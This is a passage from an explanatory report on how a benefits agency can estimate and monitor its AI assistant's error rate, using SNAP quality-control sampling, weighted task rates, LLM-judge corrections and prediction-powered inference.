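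US states already do something similar for the Supplemental Nutrition Assistance Program (SNAP, or food stamps). Under the federal regulation *§ 275.11 Sampling* (eCFR), each state reviews a random sample of cases every month and documents how it drew the sample. The state can't replace a sampled household with another. The agency needs the same rule for its assistant, because the conversations graders would most like to skip, such as long and confusing ones, probably contain more errors than average.

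If graders finished 90% of the sample and found 3.3% of those answers wrong, the error rate for the full sample could be as high as 13%, if every ungraded answer was also wrong. The SNAP rules use a much smaller adjustment. If a state completes less than 98% of its required sample, the government raises the state's error rate by twice the missing fraction times the standard error, a measure of how much the estimate varies by chance. For the agency, this would add about 0.1 percentage points.

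Some users ask the same question several times, and the assistant may get it wrong each time for the same reason. This hardly matters if the agency picks answers one at a time, because few of them will come from the same person. It matters much more if graders save time by reading whole conversations. If they grade *m* answers per conversation, and ρ is the correlation between errors in the same conversation, the variance of the estimate grows by a factor of

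1 + (*m* − 1) × ρ

With four answers per conversation and a correlation of 0.5, the factor is 2.5, so 400 answers are worth only 160 independent ones.

The conversations will also contain names, incomes and medical details. The agency should remove names and case numbers before grading but keep facts that graders need, such as the size of a household. Its own caseworkers already handle this kind of information, but to use an outside machine grader, the agency would need a contract covering what the vendor may do with the text. If users can opt out of review, the error rate won't cover those who do, and the agency should report how many did. Deleting the conversations after grading protects users further but stops an auditor from rechecking the grades.

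### Grading the answers

The graders should be experts who know the benefit rules and have no stake in the result. States that report high SNAP error rates can face penalties, and those that reported low ones could earn bonuses. *FNS Quality Control Process*, an audit by the US Department of Agriculture's inspector general, found that states had used consultants and review committees to argue away individual errors, which made the official error rate too low. The team that built the assistant would have a similar conflict of interest.

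Even disinterested experts disagree, and a high overall agreement rate can hide how much. Suppose two experts grade the same 200 answers. The first marks eight as wrong and the second marks ten, but only four answers are marked wrong by both. The experts agree on 190 of the 200 answers, or 95%, but on only four of the 14 that at least one of them marked wrong. The error rate is 2% if both experts must mark an answer wrong for it to count as an error, and 7% if one is enough.

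Discussing disputed labels helps, but it won't settle every disagreement. Atasoy and colleagues had two people independently review disputed hallucination labels. The reviewers agreed on 88% of the cases in one dataset and 83% in the other, even though both saw the same explanations from two language models.

The agency therefore has a second expert recheck every answer the first marked as wrong and a random tenth of the answers that passed. A third expert settles disagreements. Rechecking only the marked answers would be cheaper, but it could only lower the estimated error rate, because nobody would find the errors the first expert missed. Each missed error found in the random tenth represents about ten in the full sample.

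### Combining the four tasks

After these checks, the agency has 164 errors in 1,600 answers:

| Task | Errors in 400 answers | Error rate | Estimated wrong answers a month |
|---|---|---|---|
| Directions | 4 | 1% | 700 |
| Letters | 20 | 5% | 1,000 |
| Eligibility | 60 | 15% | 1,200 |
| Appeals | 80 | 20% | 400 |

Weighting each task's error rate by its share of the traffic gives the overall rate:

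0.70 × 1% + 0.20 × 5% + 0.08 × 15% + 0.02 × 20% = 3.3%

An unweighted average of the four rates would be 10.25%, about three times too high, because it counts appeals as 25% of the traffic instead of 2%.

The confidence interval depends on the variance. If *w* is a task's share of the traffic, *p* its error rate and *n* the number of answers graded, then

variance = sum over the tasks of *w*² × *p*(1 − *p*) ÷ *n*

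For directions, this is 0.70² × 0.01 × 0.99 ÷ 400, or about 0.0000121. Letters add 0.0000048, eligibility 0.0000020 and appeals 0.0000002, for a total of 0.0000191. The standard error is the square root of this total, 0.44 percentage points. The 95% interval is the estimate plus or minus 1.96 standard errors, or about 2.4% to 4.2%. According to The Hamilton Project's *The SNAP state cost shift policy leaves the program's existence to chance*, the Department of Agriculture calculates the intervals for states' SNAP error rates the same way.

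This method slightly understates the uncertainty when a large task has only a few errors. Directions account for nearly two thirds of the variance, and their 1% error rate is based on only four errors. Combining Wilson intervals for each task handles small counts better and gives a range of about 2.7% to 4.5%.

The interval also affects whether the agency can tell if the assistant meets a target. If the vendor's contract caps errors at 4%, the estimate of 3.3% is under the cap, but the true rate could be above it. If the cap is 3%, the vendor could argue that the agency hasn't proved a breach. The contract should state who gets the benefit of the doubt. SNAP gives it to the states. Under eCFR's *§ 275.23 Determination of State agency program performance*, a state faces a penalty only if there is a 95% statistical probability that its error rate is more than 105% of the national figure, for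 at least the second year in a row.

The rate can also change without any change to the assistant. Suppose new rules confuse people, and eligibility questions rise from 8% to 20% of traffic while directions fall from 70% to 58%. With the same four error rates, the overall rate is now

0.58 × 1% + 0.20 × 5% + 0.20 × 15% + 0.02 × 20% = 5.0%

The agency would see about 1,700 more wrong answers a month from the same model.

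### How many answers to grade from each task

Neyman allocation, a standard method, would estimate the overall rate more efficiently than grading 400 answers from every task. It makes each task's sample proportional to *w* × √(*p*(1 − *p*)), so large tasks with variable results get the most. Here it would assign 744 answers to directions, 466 to letters, 305 to eligibility and 85 to appeals. The margin of error for the overall rate would shrink from 0.86 points to 0.73, but the margin for appeals, where the assistant does worst, would grow from about 4 points to 8.5.

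Neyman allocation also requires the agency to know roughly how error-prone each group is before it has graded anything. Liu, Zou and colleagues (2026), in *Human Evaluation with Automatic Scores*, tried estimating this from a machine grader's scores for 19 question-answering systems. The mean squared error ranged from 50% lower to 72% higher than when each group was sampled in proportion to its size. In the worst case, the machine's scores rated one group of answers as almost certainly good, so the method cut that group's sample from 25 to five, although people had rejected 23% of the group's answers.

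Equal samples can also make the overall estimate much less accurate. Choi, Kuai and colleagues (2026), in *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy*, sorted a model's answers to multiple-choice questions into groups of very different sizes by the model's stated confidence. When they divided 200 human checks equally among the groups, the accuracy estimate was typically off by 4.6 points, compared with 2.5 points when they divided the checks in proportion to group size. The agency avoids this problem because its largest task has by far the lowest error rate. Its equal samples are about as precise overall as 1,600 answers picked at random from all the traffic, and they provide far more information about appeals.

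### Giving more weight to serious errors

Of the errors that the graders found, one was major for directions, 10 for letters, 30 for eligibility and 60 for appeals. The same weighting gives the rate of major errors:

0.70 × 0.25% + 0.20 × 2.5% + 0.08 × 7.5% + 0.02 × 15% = 1.6%

The 95% interval is about 1.1% to 2.1%. Appeals are 2% of the traffic but produce 19% of the major errors. Eligibility and appeals together make up 10% of the traffic and produce 57% of the major errors.

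If the agency sends both kinds of question to its staff, the error rate for the remaining answers drops to 1.9%, and the major-error rate to 0.75%. But staff would have to handle 10,000 more questions a month, and they would make mistakes too, so the agency should grade a sample of their answers before assuming that the switch helps.

Some organizations combine severity and frequency in one number by giving each error a weight. SNAP's payment error rate weights errors by dollar amount. It divides the total value of overpayments and underpayments by the value of all benefits issued, so a $200 mistake counts ten times as much as a $20 one. An assistant's wrong answers rarely have such a clear dollar value, and any weights the agency picked would be debatable.

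It can often make a decision without settling on exact weights. Suppose a new version of the assistant would make minor errors in 4% of answers and major ones in 1.2%, compared with 1.7% and 1.6% now. Its total error rate is worse, at 5.2% instead of 3.3%. But if *k* is the number of minor errors that do as much harm as one major error, the new version is better whenever

4 + 1.2*k* < 1.7 + 1.6*k*

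which is true when *k* is more than about six. Most people would probably accept six wrong closing times to prevent one missed appeal, so the agency should prefer the new version.

### Correcting for an imperfect grader

Grading 1,600 answers by hand is slow, so the agency might have another language model grade all 100,000. The machine will miss some errors and flag some sound answers. The share it flags is

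flagged rate = true rate × sensitivity + (1 − true rate) × (1 − specificity)

Rearranging this gives the true rate:

true rate = (flagged rate + specificity − 1) ÷ (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Suppose the machine flags 8% of answers and has a sensitivity of 80%. If its specificity is 95%, the estimated true error rate is (0.08 + 0.95 − 1) ÷ (0.80 + 0.95 − 1), or 4%. If its specificity is 92%, the estimate is 0%, because false alarms would account for every flag. A three-point difference in specificity therefore changes the estimate from 4,000 errors a month to none.

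The agency therefore needs a very good estimate of specificity, which only people can provide. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, give a formula that accounts for this uncertainty. Write *q* for the flagged rate, *t* for the true rate, *s* for sensitivity and *c* for specificity. If the machine grades *N* answers, and people have checked its verdicts on *a* wrong answers and *b* sound ones, then

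variance ≈ [*q*(1 − *q*) ÷ *N* + *t*² × *s*(1 − *s*) ÷ *a* + (1 − *t*)² × *c*(1 − *c*) ÷ *b*] ÷ (*s* + *c* − 1)²

With 100 wrong answers and 400 sound ones, the 4% estimate has a margin of error of 2.8 percentage points. If people had graded 500 random answers without using the machine, the margin would have been 1.7 points. At a 4% error rate, people would also have to read about 2,500 answers to find 100 wrong ones, unless the agency already had some from earlier tests. More machine grades wouldn't help much, because nearly all the uncertainty comes from the 400 sound answers.

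This example isn't unusual. Choi and colleagues had eight models judge one another's multiple-choice answers, which made 56 pairs. The machine judge would have reduced the number of human checks needed for a given precision in only six pairs, even with ideal sampling and free machine grading. Claude Sonnet 5 judged GPT-5.5's answers correctly 84% of the time, but using its judgments would have required about four times as many human checks as ignoring them. GPT-5.5 answered about 81% of the questions correctly, so approving every answer would have been almost as accurate as using Claude's judgments.

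Reusing an old estimate of the machine judge's accuracy after the assistant changes is also risky. Fiedler (2026) found in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* that the same judge was much better at telling right biology answers from wrong ones for one model than for another. Using one correction for both models can then produce an apparently confident finding that the better model is worse.

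The formula also applies to human reviewers. If the agency's experts catch 90% of errors and pass 99% of sound answers, its estimated error rate falls from 3.3% to 2.6%. If they catch only 80% of errors but raise no false alarms, the estimate rises instead to 4.1%. If they wrongly flag 1% of sound answers, all four errors for directions could be false alarms, which is another reason to have a second expert check them.

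### Combining many machine grades with a few human ones

Prediction-powered inference is usually a better way to use a machine grader. The machine grades every answer, people grade a random sample, and the difference between their error rates on that sample corrects the machine's overall rate. Suppose the machine flags 8% of all 100,000 answers as errors. In a random sample of 1,000, it flags 8.6%, while people find errors in 4.4%. The machine's rate is 4.2 points too high on the sample, so the corrected estimate for all the answers is 8% minus 4.2 points, or 3.8%.

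A refined version called PPI++ starts from the human grades and gives the machine only as much weight as it deserves:

estimate = human rate in the sample + λ × (machine rate for all answers − machine rate in the sample)

A weight (λ) of 1 gives the basic method, and a weight of 0 uses only the human grades. When the machine has graded far more answers than people have, the best weight is the covariance of the human and machine grades divided by the variance of the machine grades. If the machine grader has 80% sensitivity and 95% specificity, and the true error rate is 4%, this weight is about 0.39, so the estimate becomes 4.4% + 0.39 × (8% − 8.6%), or 4.2%.

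The weight matters a lot when errors are rare. With a weight of 0.39, combining the 1,000 human grades with the machine's grades gives an estimate about as precise as 1,400 human grades would give alone. With a weight of 1, which the basic method uses, the estimate is only as precise as one from about 700 human grades, because the machine's many false alarms add more noise than its grades remove. An agency using the basic method here would have gotten a more precise estimate from its 1,000 human grades alone.

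Survey statisticians have used these methods for decades under other names. *PPI is the Difference Estimator* (Mozer, 2026) shows that the basic version of PPI is identical to a formula from the 1970s and that PPI++ is the same as another established survey method. SNAP regulations also use the PPI++ formula. Federal reviewers recheck some of the cases that a state has already reviewed, and the formula uses their results to correct the state's findings, which take the place of the machine's.

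Adding machine grades moderately reduces the number of human grades needed to evaluate a language model. Merad, Martinon and Raki (2026), in *Industrializing Prediction-Powered Inference*, tested their free software on 568 conversations in which experts had judged whether an assistant's behavior posed a security risk. A machine grader put the share of risky conversations at about 66%, but the true share was about 53%. Combining the machine's grades with 100 human grades gave an estimate as precise as one from 143 to 157 human grades alone, and the confidence intervals contained the true share as often as they should. However, about half of those conversations were risky, so the reduction could differ for an assistant that is wrong 3% of the time.

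A machine grader can also help choose which answers people should read. Liu and colleagues sorted answers into ten bands by machine score, sampled each band in proportion to its size, and took a weighted average of the human grades. On four comparisons of human preferences, each with two machine graders, the mean squared error would have been 7% to 62% higher without the bands. With the bands, the best possible linear correction would have reduced the error by only another 1% to 5%. The agency could therefore get most of the benefit without a correction formula. It shouldn't use too many bands, though. With 100 human grades, one dataset was split into 40 groups, most of which got only two grades, and five bands worked better than ten.

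According to Fiedler, PPI++ also works better than the sensitivity formula when the machine grader is weak. But it needs human grades from the system and traffic that the agency is measuring now. Lee and colleagues point out that the sensitivity formula can remain valid when the mix of answers changes, provided that the machine's sensitivity and specificity stay the same. This is a big assumption for the agency, because a machine that can spot a wrong office address may well miss a wrong income limit.

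### Rare severe errors and errors that users catch

A sample of 1,600 answers gives little information about rare, serious errors. Even if none of the graded answers told someone to withdraw a valid claim, by the 3/*n* rule this could still happen in up to 0.75% of answers about directions, or 525 a month.

The agency can narrow this estimate by checking the kinds of answers where mistakes are most dangerous. For instance, software could pull out every answer that mentions withdrawing a claim. If there are 3,000 a month and experts check a random 600 without finding a mistake, at most about 0.5% of the 3,000, or 15 a month, give bad advice. This limit doesn't cover answers the software missed. Complaints also help find dangerous answers, but they aren't useful for calculating an error rate.

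The agency should be cautious about subtracting the errors that users will notice before any harm is done, because people are probably best at noticing the errors that matter least. If users catch half of the minor errors and a tenth of the major ones, the rate of uncaught errors drops from 3.3% to 2.3%, but the rate of uncaught major errors only drops from 1.6% to 1.4%. *The Decision to Verify* (2026) describes an experiment in which people who trusted chatbots more did worse when the chatbot's first answer was wrong, and some seemed to agree with it whatever it told them. Someone who asks a benefits agency how long they have to appeal presumably doesn't know the answer and has good reason to trust the agency's website.

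The simplest solution is to publish an error rate that includes the errors users catch. If the agency also wants to know how many errors users miss, it can call a sample of those who received wrong answers. It should call users affected by major errors in any case, while there is still time to fix the problem.

### Estimates before launch

Before launch there is no traffic to sample, so the agency has to make separate estimates of the task mix and the error rate for each task. It can use existing test questions to estimate the error rates. Vals AI's *Public Benefits Bench* has 459 SNAP scenarios with grading criteria validated by policy experts. *SNAP scenarios* has 500 questions, mainly about California, based on how often different types of error occur in national SNAP reviews.

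That is a sensible way to find hard questions, but the mix will differ from what people would ask an assistant. Few of the hard questions would be about where to upload a pay stub, for example. The agency can better estimate the mix from its call center's records, though people may ask a website things they wouldn't ask a person.

Since the agency can't know the mix of questions, it should calculate the overall rate for several mixes. If its tests gave the same four error rates as the later sample, the overall rate would be 3.3% for the first mix and 5.0% for the one with more eligibility questions. If directions were only 40% of traffic, letters 30%, eligibility 20% and appeals 10%, the rate would be 6.9%. It would be more honest for the agency to forecast a rate between 3% and 7%, depending on what people ask, than to give any single figure.

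A pilot can then supply the first real questions. Nava PBC, a company that builds digital services for governments, tested a benefits chatbot in a randomized trial with 125 caseworkers and then in a 14-week pilot. Digital Government Hub's *Helping the Helpers* reports that the chatbot improved caseworkers' accuracy by an average of 40%, with the largest gains in the hardest cases, and that usage tended to decline over the pilot. The 40% describes caseworkers' accuracy, so it can't be converted into an error rate for the chatbot. The decline in usage complicates sampling, because people who keep using a tool may ask different questions from those who stop. Caseworkers also phrase questions differently from applicants, so an agency planning a public assistant should include applicants in its pilot.

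### Repeating the estimate after changes

The agency should grade a new sample whenever it changes the model, the instructions or the search tool, and after any major update to the benefit rules. It should then compare the results task by task, or recalculate the overall rate using the new error rates and the old traffic shares. If the overall rate has risen from 3.3% to 5.0%, but the recalculated rate is still 3.3%, people are asking harder questions and the assistant hasn't got worse.

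Small changes in the error rate are hard to detect. With 1,600 answers in each sample, the measured rate has to change by about 1.2 percentage points before chance becomes an unlikely explanation. A smaller change is enough if both versions answer the same questions.

Between changes, the agency could grade 50 answers from each task every month. The margin for one month would be about 2.4 points, which is small enough to notice a serious failure. Over six months, the margin would shrink to about one point.

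If each monthly check has a 5% chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one in a year is 46%. Merad and colleagues' software includes a method that keeps the total chance of a false alarm below a chosen limit, however many times the agency checks. They recommend at least 50 human grades per batch. The method tracks the average since monitoring began, so after a long good period it can be slow to detect that the assistant has got worse. They suggest using only recent batches to make it more sensitive.

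### What it costs, and a minimum version

At ten minutes per answer, the agency's costs for the first year look like this:

| Work | Answers reviewed | Hours |
|---|---|---|
| First sample | 1,600 | 267 |
| Second reviews (164 marked as wrong, 144 that passed) | 308 | 51 |
| Monitoring, 200 a month for 11 months | 2,200 | 367 |
| Total | 4,108 | 685 |

This is roughly a third of one person's working year, for an assistant that gives 1.2 million answers in that time. Halving the margin of error on the first estimate would take 6,400 answers instead of 1,600, which probably isn't worth the extra work. SNAP rules generally require the largest states to review at least 2,400 active cases a year, so this amount of checking is normal for a public agency.

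A charity whose assistant gives 2,000 answers a month can't spend 685 hours on this. But it can still learn a lot from 200 answers picked at random from a normal month, which would take about 33 hours. It doesn't need to sort them by task or use any formula, because in a simple random sample the error rate is just the number of errors divided by 200. The table shows what different results would mean:

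| Errors found in 200 answers | Error rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | up to 1.5% |
| 7 | 3.5% | 1.7% to 7.0% |
| 20 | 10% | 6.6% to 14.9% |

A buyer can use these intervals to tell a good assistant from a bad one, but they are too wide to show whether the error rate is the 3% a vendor promised or 4%.

The charity should also check 50 answers from whichever task could do the most harm, and keep them separate from the 200. If ten of the 50 are wrong, the error rate for that task is probably between 11% and 33%, which is more than enough reason to stop the assistant from answering those questions. After that, the charity could grade 25 answers a month, which would take about four hours. SNAP rules set the same pace for the smallest states, which must review at least 300 active cases a year.

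Small buyers can also share the grading. If ten charities use the same product with the same instructions and documents, each can grade 160 answers, 40 from each task, for a joint sample of 1,600. Each charity can then apply the joint error rates to its own mix of questions. A charity that has added its own documents would need to check some of its own answers first, because the joint rates may not apply to it.
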